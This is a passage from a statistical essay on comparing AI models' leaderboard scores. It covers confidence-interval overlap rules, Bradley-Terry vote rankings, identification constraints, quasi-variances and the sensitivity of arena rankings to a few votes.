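
Simulations agree with the formula even though real estimates are only approximately normal. Toxicologists often estimate the concentration of a poison that kills half the animals exposed to it by fitting a probit curve like the one in IRT, where this concentration corresponds to an item's difficulty. Wheeler, Park and Bailer (2006), in *Comparing median lethal concentration values using confidence interval overlap or ratio tests*, simulated pairs of experiments with six concentrations and 30 animals at each. When the two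 lethal concentrations were equal, the 95% intervals did not overlap in only 0.4% to 0.5% of 2,000 simulations. A direct test on the logarithm of their ratio gave a false positive in 3.5% to 4.4%.

### The differences it misses

Suppose the true difference between two abilities is δ times s<sub>D</sub>. The power of the rule is then

$$\text{power}=\Phi(\delta-c)+\Phi(-\delta-c),\qquad c=\frac{1.96\,(s_1+s_2)}{s_D}$$

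The value of c is 1.96 for the direct test and 2.77 for the non-overlap rule with equal, independent errors. The direct test has 80% power when δ is 2.80. At the same δ, the non-overlap rule has a power of Φ(2.80 − 2.77), or about 51%.

| Power of the direct test | Power of the non-overlap rule |
|---|---|
| 50% | 21% |
| 80% | 51% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 95% | 80% |

Raising the non-overlap rule's power from 51% to 80% would take about 66% more questions of the same kind or a larger true difference between the models. With 200 questions, the direct test has an 80% chance of distinguishing a model with a true success rate of 55% from one with a rate of about 69%. The non-overlap rule would have the same chance only if the better model's rate were about 72%.

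If the two models' estimates have a correlation of 0.5, requiring their intervals not to overlap misses real differences much more often. This rule would have only a 13% chance of detecting a difference that a direct test using the correlation would detect 80% of the time.

Wheeler and colleagues found almost the same loss of power in their simulations. When the direct test had about 80% power, the overlap method had about 50%. To have an even chance of detecting a difference, the overlap method needed the difference to be about 40% larger than the direct test did, which is close to the theoretical ratio of 2.77 to 1.96.

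### What overlapping bars show

In the running example, the rule separates one pair of models but does not separate two other pairs. The table is based on the assumption that the errors are independent, which the Rasch model implies when the item parameters are known. Here z is the estimated difference divided by s<sub>D</sub>.

| Pair | Difference in ability | 95% intervals | z | P value | 95% interval for the difference |
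|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.647 | Gap of 0.066 | 3.08 | 0.002 | 0.24 to 1.06 |
| A and B | 0.525 | Overlap of 0.059 | 2.49 | 0.013 | 0.11 to 0.94 |
| B and C | 0.122 | Overlap of 0.437 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.27 to 0.52 |

The intervals for A and B overlap because their estimates are less than 0.583 apart, which is 1.96 times the sum of the standard errors. The direct test requires a difference of only 0.413, which A's lead exceeds, so A is significantly better. A's interval does not overlap the interval of any model with 113 or fewer correct answers, while the direct test finds A significantly better than any model with 121 or fewer. A reader who took overlap to mean "no significant difference" would therefore be wrong about models with 114 to 121 correct answers.

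Published data also include cases where two intervals overlap but a direct test finds a significant difference. Ryan and Leadbetter describe a survey of Texas schoolchildren's attitudes to bicycle helmets in which the proportions agreeing with a statement differed by 0.253 between two age groups. The two 95% intervals overlapped by 0.003, yet the direct test gave a P value of 0.0099. In one experiment that Wheeler and colleagues analyzed, the intervals for two lethal concentrations were 15.2 to 18.0 and 17.6 to 20.5, and the P value was 0.014.

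Schenker and Gentleman (2001) showed in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap* that, for estimates that are approximately normal and independent in large samples, the direct test finds a significant difference whenever the two intervals do not overlap, but can also find one when they do. They advise against using overlap for formal tests unless the analyst knows the method's deficiencies and lacks the information for a better one. If the errors are independent, readers of a leaderboard usually have that information, because they can divide half the width of each 95% interval by 1.96 to get the standard errors, and then calculate z.

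Researchers commonly make the mistake of believing that overlapping intervals rule out a significant difference. *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2009) reports that Schenker and Gentleman found more than 60 articles in health science journals that treated touching 95% intervals as the boundary of significance. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), 473 researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine journals adjusted a chart until they thought two means were just significantly different. Many severely misunderstood the error bars, and many did not realize that it matters whether the two means are independent. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, still lists the belief about overlap among common errors.

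#### Reading the amount of overlap

Cumming offers a more accurate way to read a chart of independent estimates. It uses the length of an interval's arm, which is the distance from the estimate to the end of the interval. If two 95% intervals overlap by no more than about half the average arm, P is about 0.05 or less. If they just touch, P is about 0.01 or less. With large samples and equal widths, the exact values are 0.038 for an overlap of half an arm and 0.006 for intervals that touch. P is roughly 0.2 if the intervals overlap by a whole arm, and 0.001 or less if there is a gap of half an arm between them.

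The intervals for A and B overlap by a fifth of an arm, so the difference is significant by Cumming's rule, which is correct here. Those for B and C overlap by more than one and a half arms. The rule works if neither arm is more than twice as long as the other and, for means, if each sample has at least ten observations. Cumming found that it also works for percentages, whose intervals are often lopsided, if one uses the lengths of the two arms that overlap. It does not work for correlated estimates, because the chart does not show the correlation.

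An exact geometric version, which Cumming credits to John Sall, works for independent estimates with intervals of any width. Each estimate is the center of a circle whose radius is the length of the interval's arm. P is exactly 0.05 when the two circles cross at right angles, because the square of the distance between their centers then equals the sum of the squares of their radii, which is the same condition as in the direct test.

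#### Evidence that two models are equal

Even a large overlap, like that of B and C, is only weak evidence that two models are equally good. The interval for their difference still allows B to be better by 0.52 logits.

To show that two models are practically equal, an analyst has to rule out any difference large enough to matter. *Visual tests using several safe confidence intervals* (Mathieu, 2025) gives a test that accepts equality only if the two intervals overlap and together span no more than a difference chosen beforehand. If each interval contains its model's true ability, the two abilities cannot be further apart than this span. The intervals for B and C together span 0.68 logits, more than the estimated gap between A and C.

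### Bars that make overlap a valid test

Because readers compare bars anyway, some statisticians have redrawn them so that two bars just touch when the P value for the difference is 0.05. If the estimates are independent and have equal standard errors, each bar must extend 1.96/√2, or 1.39, standard errors either side of the estimate, which makes it an 83.4% confidence interval. Drawn this way, the bar for model A runs from 0.63 to 1.06, B's from 0.12 to 0.52 and C's from 0.00 to 0.40. A's bar now overlaps neither of the others, while B's and C's still overlap, which agrees with the direct tests.

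Goldstein and Healy (1995), in *The Graphical Presentation of a Collection of Means*, proposed bars of this kind for charts of school performance, where parents and officials each want to compare a few schools they choose themselves. Leaderboard readers are in much the same position. The method keeps the average error rate across comparisons at the required level, so the rate for a particular pair can be higher or lower. *Contrasting Diversity Values* simulated samples from log-normal populations and found that 84% intervals best imitated a test at the 5% level, 94% intervals a test at the 1% level and 76% intervals a test at the 10% level.

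No single confidence level works for every pair. Payton, Greenstone and Schenker (2003), in *Overlapping confidence intervals or standard error intervals*, derived formulas for these intervals and recommended them when no standard test exists. Maghsoodloo and Huang obtained the same levels for unequal independent errors. The next table also includes correlated errors, and its last column shows the effect of using 83.4% bars throughout a chart.

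| Standard errors | Correlation | Level at which touching means P = 0.05 | Size of the rule with 83.4% bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 83.4% | 0.05 |
| One twice the other | 0 | 85.6% | 0.063 |
| One five times the other | 0 | 90.4% | 0.10 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 67.3% | 0.006 |
| Equal | −0.5 | 91.0% | 0.11 |
| Equal | −1 | 95% | 0.17 |

Non-overlapping 83.4% intervals do not guarantee that a difference is significant at the 5% level, as non-overlapping 95% intervals do. Unequal standard errors or a negative correlation between the errors can double or triple the test's error rate, while a positive correlation still makes the test too strict.

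Cumming also objects that readers will mistake the shorter bars for ordinary 95% intervals and think each estimate is more precise than it is. This is a serious drawback on a leaderboard, where people also use the bars to judge how well the developers have measured a single model. A chart could show both, with a thick bar for comparisons inside a thin 95% interval, but its caption would have to explain the difference.

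#### Comparing every model with one reference

When one model is of special interest, such as a developer's current release, an analyst can make the comparisons exact for any mixture of standard errors. Wright and colleagues describe a method that keeps the ordinary 95% interval for the reference and gives every other estimate a "comparison interval". If the reference has standard error s<sub>0</sub> and another model has s<sub>k</sub>, the arm of the comparison interval is

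$$w_k = 1.96\left(\sqrt{s_0^2+s_k^2}-s_0\right)$$

The two arms then add up to 1.96s<sub>D</sub>, so the bars do not overlap if and only if the direct test is significant. With B as the reference, its bar still runs from 0.04 to 0.60. A's comparison interval, 0.72 to 0.98, does not overlap B's bar. C's comparison interval, 0.09 to 0.32, lies inside B's bar.

The bars for A and C now show only how each model compares with B, so readers should not compare them with each other or treat them as confidence intervals. If the errors are correlated, the analyst can replace the square root with the correct s<sub>D</sub>. But with equal standard errors and a correlation above 0.5, s<sub>D</sub> is smaller than s<sub>0</sub>, and the formula gives an arm of negative length. It is then better to plot each model's difference from B with its own confidence interval, so that readers can check whether the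 interval includes zero.

In *Comparative Confidence Intervals*, Corotto more generally recommends bars designed for comparison and traces their mathematics to the statistician John Tukey. Wright and colleagues illustrate another option, which keeps the confidence intervals unchanged and adds a table beside them. Each column compares the other populations with one reference population, and shading marks those that differ significantly from it. They used the table to compare average commuting times in the 50 US states and Washington, DC. A leaderboard could include a similar table for models, with shading based on direct tests that allow for correlation.

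### A guarantee that needs no normality

The sizes and powers above depend on the errors being normally distributed, which is a poor assumption for short benchmarks or nearly perfect scores. A weaker guarantee requires only that the 95% intervals are valid and equal-tailed, meaning that each lies entirely above the true ability at most 2.5% of the time and entirely below it at most 2.5% of the time.

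Let L<sub>1</sub> be the lower end of model 1's interval and U<sub>2</sub> the upper end of model 2's. Suppose model 1 is in truth no better than model 2, so θ<sub>1</sub> ≤ θ<sub>2</sub>, but the rule declares it better because L<sub>1</sub> is greater than U<sub>2</sub>. If L<sub>1</sub> were at or below θ<sub>1</sub> and U<sub>2</sub> at or above θ<sub>2</sub>, then

$$L_1\le\theta_1\le\theta_2\le U_2$$

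and the intervals would overlap or touch. At least one interval must therefore have missed its target, either model 1's by lying too high or model 2's by lying too low. Each of these misses has a probability of at most 2.5%, so the probability that at least one occurs is at most 5%. This holds however the two errors depend on each other.

If one model is better, only a claim in favor of the other can be false, so the chance of a false claim is at most 5%. If the two are exactly equal, a claim in either direction is false, and the chance is at most 5% for each direction, or 10% in total. The 5% bound for a single direction depends on the intervals having equal tails. If each interval's misses all fell on one side, which strong shrinkage can cause for an unusual model, the chance of a false claim in one direction could reach 10%.

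Mathieu states the same bound more generally. For intervals with confidence 1 − α, the total error is at most 2α, and Mathieu notes that it is often lower. Mathieu then constructs intervals for averages of bounded scores, such as marks between 0 and 1, for which the bound is much tighter. The method tests each possible average with an e-variable, a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if that average is the true one. In that case, the e-variable has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, so a 95% interval contains every average whose e-variable stays below 20.

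With large samples and suitable settings, the chance of a false claim in each direction approaches α<sup>3/2</sup>, which is 1.1% when α is 0.05. One version stays valid even if an analyst checks the results after every new observation and stops when they look favorable. Mathieu used these tests to compare learning algorithms. The tests assume that the two samples are independent, but two models' scores on the same questions generally are not. Intervals that allow for any distribution of scores and for repeated checking also tend to be wider, which reduces the tests' power.

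### When the guarantee fails

All of these results require standard errors that are at least roughly right. When the two estimates have equal standard errors and independent errors, the rule is strict enough that its false positive rate stays below 5% until the reported standard errors are about 29% too small. Cheng and Yuan found a larger shortfall than that for strong examinees, which would raise the rate to between 8% and 10% if the estimates were normally distributed. When the errors have a correlation of −1, any understatement of the standard errors pushes the rate above 5%.

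A bias that favors one model is a more serious problem than intervals that are too narrow. For example, one model may have learned the errors in the benchmark's answer key. Adding questions narrows the intervals but does not remove the bias, so with enough questions, two equally good models will almost certainly have intervals that do not overlap.

The chance that two equally able models have intervals that don't overlap also depends on the confidence level. Some charts show 90% intervals, which are 16% shorter than 95% intervals. With equal, independent errors, that chance is then 2%, still below 5%. It rises to 5.3% if one standard error is five times the other, and to 10% if the errors have a correlation of −1. For independent 90% intervals, Cumming suggests that an overlap of up to a quarter of an arm (half the interval's length) indicates a P value of about 0.05 or less.

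The rule is much less safe when the bars extend one standard error either way. When two such bars just touch, P is 0.16, so treating any gap between them as significant would wrongly find a difference between equally good models about one time in six. Readers therefore cannot rely on the rule when a chart does not define its bars.

The 0.56% is also valid only if the two models were chosen before anyone saw the results. If ten models are equally good and have equal, independent errors, the intervals around the highest and lowest estimates fail to overlap about 15% of the time. Ranking many models therefore calls for wider intervals or a stricter threshold.

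The intervals behind the MATH500 claim are actually credible intervals. If the posterior is normal and two of them do not overlap, the probability that the higher model is better exceeds 97.5%, whatever the correlation. If the two models' posteriors are also independent and equally wide, it exceeds 99.7%. For a pair named in advance, "95% confidence" is therefore an understatement. The prior affects these probabilities, but probably only slightly with 500 questions.

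The choice of the pair is a bigger weakness. Xu and colleagues picked their two models as an illustration from a finished chart that ranks dozens, and the 0.05 level does not hold for a pair chosen after seeing the results. They also limit the claim to ability "in this dataset", so it applies only to competition mathematics of this kind.

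## Head-to-head rankings, where every ability is relative

The false-positive rate of the non-overlap rule depends on the correlation between the errors of the two estimates. On a leaderboard built from votes, that correlation depends partly on the analyst's arbitrary choice of zero. Votes show only how models compare with each other, so each ability and its error bar are relative to that zero. Two charts of the same votes can therefore have bars of different widths, and two models' bars may overlap on one chart but not on the other.

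### From votes to abilities

Let V<sub>ij</sub> be the number of votes between models i and j, and W<sub>ij</sub> the number that i wins. If there are no ties, the log-likelihood of the Bradley-Terry model is

$$\ell(\theta)=\sum_{i\neq j}W_{ij}\log\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j)$$

Setting its slope to zero gives one equation for each model:

$$\sum_j W_{ij}=\sum_j V_{ij}\,\sigma(\hat\theta_i-\hat\theta_j)$$

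The estimates are the abilities at which every model's expected number of wins equals its actual number of wins. If only two models compete and the first wins 60 of 100 votes, the estimated difference in their abilities is ln(60/40), or 0.405 logits.

The equations don't always have a finite solution. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) shows that a finite solution exists if, however we split the models into two groups, each group contains a model that has beaten one in the other. If a model has won every vote, this condition fails and the model's estimated ability is infinite.

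Because there are several unknown abilities, the Fisher information is a matrix. Let p<sub>ij</sub> be the chance that i beats j, and let w<sub>ij</sub> = V<sub>ij</sub>p<sub>ij</sub>(1 − p<sub>ij</sub>) be the information from their votes. The diagonal entry for model i is the sum of its w<sub>ij</sub>, and the entry for i and j is −w<sub>ij</sub>. For the two models above, this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}24&-24\\-24&24\end{pmatrix}$$

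The variance is 1 divided by the information when only one ability is unknown. With several unknown abilities, we have to invert the information matrix, but this one has no inverse because each row adds up to zero. Adding the same number to every ability leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the votes contain no information about the overall level of ability. Wu and colleagues prove that if the condition on wins holds, this is the only direction in which the likelihood is flat, so one identification constraint is enough.

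Analysts commonly either fix one model's ability at zero (a reference constraint) or make the abilities add up to zero (a sum constraint). With a reference constraint, the analyst deletes the fixed model's row and column from the information matrix and inverts the rest, which here gives the other model a variance of 1/24 and a standard error of 0.204. With a sum constraint, the covariance matrix is the pseudoinverse of the information matrix, which inverts it in every direction except the flat one. Each of the two models then has a standard error of 0.102.

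Many arenas multiply abilities by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, to put them on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The next table shows the same 100 votes under both constraints, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Constraint | Model 1 | Model 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 fixed at zero | 70.4 (0.9 to 139.9) | 0 (no interval) | 70.4 (0.9 to 139.9) |
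| Abilities sum to zero | 35.2 (0.5 to 70.0) | −35.2 (−70.0 to −0.5) | 70.4 (0.9 to 139.9) |

Changing the constraint subtracts the same number from every estimate. That number depends on the votes and so has an error of its own, which changes the variance of each ability. It cancels when we subtract one ability from another. If C is the covariance matrix under any constraint,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_i-\hat\theta_j)=C_{ii}+C_{jj}-2C_{ij}$$

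All three terms on the right can change with the constraint, but the total cannot.

### Ten nearly equal models

Suppose ten models are nearly equal and people vote 100 times on every pair, for a total of 4,500 votes. Each vote contributes 0.25 to the information, so each pair contributes 25. The information matrix has 225 on its diagonal and −25 everywhere else. Under the sum constraint, the covariance matrix has 0.0036 on its diagonal and −0.0004 elsewhere, so each model's standard error is 0.06 logits, or 10.4 Elo points.

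The variance of the difference between two abilities is 0.0036 + 0.0036 + 0.0008 = 0.008, which gives a standard error of 15.5 Elo points. In a direct test, the difference is therefore significant at the 5% level if it is at least about 30 points, which corresponds to the higher-rated model winning 54% of votes.

The 100 votes between two models would not detect such a small gap alone. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026), a design for an arena where people judge AI agents that operate a computer, calculates that the 95% interval extends 68 points either way when two evenly matched contestants meet 100 times. In the ten-model example, each of the other eight models adds as much information as 50 direct votes, because both contestants have faced it 100 times. Together with the 100 direct votes, this is equivalent to 500 direct votes. The indirect evidence is reliable only to the extent that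 a single ability per model predicts all the match-ups.

If the analyst fixes a third model's ability at zero, every other ability is estimated as a difference from it, with a standard error of 15.5 points. The reference model's error affects all of these estimates, so any two of them have a correlation of 0.5. The last column below uses the size formula for the non-overlap rule.

| Constraint | Standard errors of the two models | Correlation | Gap at which 95% intervals stop overlapping | Size of the rule |
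|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities sum to zero | 10.4 each | −0.11 | 41 | 0.9% |
| A third model fixed | 15.5 each | 0.5 | 61 | 0.01% |
| One of the two models fixed | 15.5 and 0 | – | 30 | 5% |

If one model leads another by 50 points, the lead is significant in the direct test. The two models' confidence intervals overlap when a third model is the reference, but not when the abilities sum to zero.

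The correlation under the sum constraint is more negative when there are fewer models. For M equally able models with evenly spread votes, it is −1/(M − 1), and two intervals separate only when the gap between the estimates is at least √(2(M − 1)/M) times the gap the direct test requires. This factor is 1.34 for ten models, 1.15 for three and 1 for two. With two models, the intervals therefore separate exactly when the 5% test finds a difference, which is why both bars in the 60–40 example stop just short of zero.

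A reader who has only the published bars might calculate the standard error of the difference from them by assuming that the errors are independent. When the abilities of ten models are centered on zero, this gives 14.7 points instead of 15.5 and a false positive rate of 6.3%, which is close enough for most purposes. When a third model is the reference, it gives 22.0 points and a false positive rate of only 0.6%.

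#### A poorly measured reference

The choice of reference matters most when the reference appears in few comparisons. Wu and colleagues analyzed a survey in which 52 members of a statistics department chose between pairs of online activities during the COVID-19 pandemic. A widely used R package took "Virtual Meeting" as the reference because it came first in the data, although only 8 of the 750 comparisons involved it. With that reference, all the other activities had very wide intervals. Under the sum constraint, the interval for "Virtual Meeting" was wide and most of the others were fairly narrow.

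The information from eight votes is at most 2, so every difference from "Virtual Meeting" has a standard error of at least 0.71 logits. Wu and colleagues drew bars of two standard errors either way, so the bars for two other activities could separate only if their abilities differed by at least 2.8 logits. At a difference of 2.8 logits, people would choose the higher-ranked activity over the other about 94% of the time.

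Wu and colleagues prove that the sum constraint gives the smallest total variance of any linear constraint, and recommend it for that reason. It makes a better chart but adds no information about which activity people prefer, because the standard error of every difference is the same under both constraints.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, reported scores on a scale where the model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct was fixed at 1,114 points. Adding a constant to all the finished scores doesn't change the widths of their confidence intervals. But resetting Mixtral to 1,114 in every bootstrap sample would reduce its interval to zero width and change the other models' intervals. Analysts who name the anchor model in a caption should therefore also state whether they fixed its score in every bootstrap sample or only shifted the finished scores.

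#### A penalty instead of a constraint

Some analysts add a small penalty that pulls all the abilities towards zero. This gives finite estimates even for a model that has won every vote. Kovuru and Jannu subtract 0.0005 times the sum of the squared abilities from the log-likelihood. The penalty adds r = 0.001 to each diagonal entry of the information matrix, which can then be inverted.

The inverse is misleading, however, because the penalty is the only source of information about the overall level. The penalty adds 1/(Mr), which is 200 for five agents, to every entry of the covariance matrix. Each agent's 95% interval would therefore extend more than 4,800 Elo points either way. This constant cancels from the variance of any difference between two abilities. Kovuru and Jannu remove it from the individual intervals by projection, subtracting the average error from each ability's error.

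They illustrate the method with 211 invented votes on five agents, A to E. After projection, A is at 1140 (95% interval 1073 to 1206), B at 1050 (988 to 1111) and D at 941 (877 to 1005). The intervals for A and B overlap by 38 points, and those for B and D by 17. Inverting the full matrix for these votes gives A's lead over B a standard error of 50 points and a P value of 0.075. B's lead over D has a standard error of 51 points and a P value of 0.03, so B is significantly better than D even though their intervals overlap.

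Kovuru and Jannu compute their published ranges of ranks by drawing each agent's ability independently. They say that ignoring the covariance makes the ranges wider and therefore safer. In this example it has the opposite effect, because centering makes the errors of A and B negatively correlated. Assuming independence gives A's lead a standard error of 46 points instead of 50.

### Quasi-variances

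A leaderboard with 100 models has 4,950 pairs, too many for a simple chart to show the standard error of every difference. Firth and de Menezes proposed a compact substitute in 2004. They give each model a quasi-variance q<sub>i</sub>, chosen so that for every pair

$$q_i+q_j\approx\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_i-\hat\theta_j)$$

Each model gets a quasi-variance, chosen so that any two models' quasi-variances add up to roughly the variance of the difference between their estimated abilities. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) explains that the calculation minimizes a penalty for the mismatch between these two quantities, summed over all pairs. A reader can then treat the models as if their errors were independent. Because the calculation uses only the variances of differences, quasi-variances do not depend on the constraint that sets the zero point of the ability scale, and even a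 reference model with its ability fixed at zero has one.

For example, suppose X, Y and Z are nearly equal, with 400 votes comparing X and Y but only 10 comparing Z with each of the others. The table gives standard errors in Elo points.

| Method | X and Y, each | Z | Gap at which the 95% bars of X and Y stop overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z fixed at zero | 78 | 0 | 306 |
| Abilities sum to zero | 27 | 52 | 107 |
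| Quasi-standard errors | 12 | 77 | 48 |

The direct test needs a gap of only 34 points to show that X and Y differ. The sum constraint doesn't solve the problem here because Z is one of just three models, so its large error still affects the average that the analyst subtracts from X and Y. Quasi-standard errors attribute nearly all the uncertainty to Z. Combining the quasi-standard errors of X and Y gives √(12.2² + 12.2²) = 17.3 points, the correct standard error of their difference.

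With three models, quasi-variances can match the variances of all three differences exactly. With more models, there are more pairs than quasi-variances, so the match is usually approximate, and analysts should report the largest approximation error. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* applies the method to a survey in which 303 students in Vienna chose between six foreign universities. The quasi-standard errors were smaller than the ordinary ones because the errors of the original estimates were positively correlated.

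*Modelling rankings in R* (2018) recommends plotting intervals based on quasi-standard errors and treating a lack of overlap as evidence of a difference. These intervals don't depend on an arbitrary choice of reference model, but the overlap rule is too strict. It requires a gap of 48 points in the example, when 34 would be enough. Shortening the intervals to the 83.4% level corrects this when the quasi-standard errors are equal.

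These error covariances differ from the covariance in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), which describes how the performances of two chatbots vary together. That covariance is part of the statistical model, so it would remain even with unlimited votes. Ameli and colleagues show that the votes cannot determine it uniquely, but can determine the quantities that depend only on differences between chatbots.

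### Ties, repeat voters and the sandwich variance

If the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong or the votes are not independent, analysts again need the sandwich variance, now in matrix form. For each vote, let x be a list with 1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for the rest, and let y be 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie. If G people vote, the version that Kovuru and Jannu use is

$$\frac{G}{G-1}\,H^{-1}\left(\sum_{g=1}^{G}u_gu_g^{\top}\right)H^{-1},\qquad u_g=\sum_{\text{votes by }g}(y-p)\,x$$

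Here H is the information matrix with the small penalty added, and p is the predicted chance that the first model wins. The formula groups the residuals by person, just as analysts group them by passage on a benchmark, so it accounts for people who consistently favor one model. The entries of x add up to zero, so this covariance needs no projection.

Clustering the votes by person can widen the intervals. Suppose 100 people each vote ten times on the same two equally good models, and any two votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the estimated difference is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large as for independent votes, so the 95% interval extends 30 Elo points either way instead of 22.

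Kovuru and Jannu publish a clustered interval only when there are more voters than abilities to estimate. This is a minimum requirement, because with only a few more voters than abilities, the estimate of how much voters differ would still be unreliable.

Ties can also make the usual formula wrong. Chatbot Arena counted each win as two wins, and each tie as one win and one loss. With the usual formula, this double-counting would make the standard errors 29% too small, but the sandwich variance corrects for it. If each vote counts once and a tie is half a win, the usual standard errors are slightly too large, because ties make the outcomes less variable. In the CoArena example, where 29 of 211 votes were ties, the sandwich standard errors would be about 7% smaller than the usual ones for evenly matched agents.

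#### How Chatbot Arena calculated its intervals

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) fixes the first model's ability at zero and compares two kinds of confidence interval, one calculated from the sandwich variance and the other from a bootstrap that resamples the votes. It uses the sandwich intervals because they were narrower in large samples.

They also simulated votes from known abilities, with 20 trials for each setting. Coverage stayed near the intended level however many models they included, and the intervals widened as they added more. The simulated votes followed the Bradley-Terry formula, so the result does not show how the intervals perform when the formula is wrong.

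The sandwich formula that Chiang and colleagues describe does not group votes by person. They had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average, so grouping may have mattered less than it would in a small arena. A few very active users could still have had a noticeable effect.

The platform's public code kept using the bootstrap for some time. In 2025, LMArena, the company that then ran the platform, released Arena-Rank, the software behind its current leaderboards. Arena-Rank calculates intervals from a formula, which, together with other changes, made it more than 30 times faster than the old code. It also reweights the data to treat models with fewer votes fairly. Weighting matters when no set of abilities fits the results for every pair of models, because the best-fitting abilities then depend on which pairs received the most votes.

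The bootstrap still has a practical advantage for comparing models. An analyst can subtract one model's estimated ability from the other's in each bootstrap sample and use the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval. This interval accounts for the covariance between the two estimates and doesn't depend on the choice of constraint.

#### Judges who differ in reliability

Many arenas use language models as judges, and some judges are better than others at telling which answer is better. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) give each judge k a discrimination parameter γ<sub>k</sub>, so that the judge prefers model i to model j with probability σ(γ<sub>k</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub>)). A judge whose γ<sub>k</sub> is near zero votes almost at random.

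They simulated 500 datasets of votes from this model for each setting. Their 95% intervals contained the true abilities about 95% of the time. The ordinary Bradley-Terry intervals contained them less often, and their coverage fell as the number of votes grew, because the intervals narrowed around biased estimates. A sandwich variance would not remove this bias.

Despite the bias, the ordinary method recovers the right order of the models in these simulations if there are enough votes. Every judge is equally likely to see every pair, so the better model still wins more than half of the pooled votes on each pair. The low coverage shows that the method gets the distances between abilities wrong. If different judges see different pairs, the order can be wrong too.

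The extra parameters make the unit of the scale, like its zero, a matter of convention. Xu, Tan and colleagues fix the unit by requiring the logarithms of the discriminations to add up to zero. When ten language models judged Chatbot Arena conversations, the average interval was 0.264 wide with their method and 0.278 with the ordinary one, which they call a reduction of 5.4%. But the gap between the highest and lowest estimated abilities of the 20 models also fell, from 1.93 to 1.31. The intervals are wider relative to the range of abilities, so their widths do not show that the new method is more precise. The method's ranking is better evidence in its favor, because it agreed more closely with one based on human votes (a rank correlation of 0.996, compared with 0.970).

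### Two anchors: the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is also a relative scale, but it uses benchmark scores instead of votes. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI applies the two-parameter logistic formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, and calls model m's ability its capability, C<sub>m</sub>. The formula does not determine the scale's zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets both by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

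It applies these anchors to every draw from the posterior distribution:

$$\text{ECI}_m=130+20\,\frac{C_m-C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}}-C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

The two anchors therefore have no uncertainty, and every other model has a 90% credible interval for its ability relative to them. Comparing a model's interval with an anchor's fixed score directly tests whether the two differ in ability. If the interval lies entirely above 150, GPT-5's score, the posterior probability that the model is more capable than GPT-5 exceeds 95%. With plenty of data and the nearly flat priors that Epoch AI uses, this corresponds to a two-sided test at about the 10% level, so a reader who wants a 5% test needs a 95% interval.

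The comparison is much stricter when neither model is an anchor, because errors in the anchors' estimated capabilities affect both models. The next table assumes that all models' estimated capabilities have equal and independent errors before Epoch AI applies the anchors, and that the two models compared have similar capabilities.

| Position of the two models | Standard error of each, relative to a scale with known anchors | Gap needed for non-overlap, relative to a direct 10% test |
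|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| 150 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 160 | 1.87 | 2.65 |
| 170 | 2.45 | 3.46 |

The bars are wider for models further above GPT-5, even if the benchmarks measure them equally well, because an error in the distance between the anchors has a larger effect further away. Overlapping bars at the top of this index are therefore very weak evidence of a tie. Epoch AI could avoid the problem by publishing the share of posterior draws in which one model is ahead of the other, which does not depend on the anchors.

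Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the group may change the anchors, which would alter the widths of the bars without any new data. The FAQ also acknowledges that developers may report only their best scores and may optimize their models for particular benchmarks. The intervals do not measure either source of bias, but Epoch AI counters the first by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

### How few votes can change the order

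A confidence interval for a difference describes how the result would vary with another random sample of votes, but not whether it depends on a handful of the votes already collected. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. Trying every possible set would take too long, so they used calculus to approximate each vote's effect on the gap between two models. They then removed the most influential votes and recalculated the abilities exactly. This confirmed every change they report, though a smaller set of votes might sometimes have the same effect.

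The last column of the table gives the number of votes whose removal changed the group of models in first place. Its ranks are based on the non-overlap rule, under which several models can share first place.

| Dataset | Votes | Removed to change the top model | Removed to change the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (human votes) | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
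| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| MT-bench (human votes) | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

In Chatbot Arena, removing two votes put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Both were surprising losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

The two GPT-4 versions were practically tied. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, the top model changed in 23 of 100 trials. Removing 1% at random changes the estimated difference between two models by about a tenth of its standard error, so a lead that reverses this often is smaller than a tenth of a standard error. A direct test would have found no evidence of a difference between these two models.

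A significant lead is harder to overturn, but the share of votes that must be removed can still be small. In the ten-model example, removing one of the leader's wins over its rival reduces the gap by about 0.7 Elo points. A lead of 30 points, which is just significant, would disappear after about 44 removals, or 1% of the 4,500 votes. With 100 times as many votes, a lead of 3 points would be just significant, and it would disappear after about 440 removals, or 0.1% of the votes. For leads of equal statistical significance, the share that must be removed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes.

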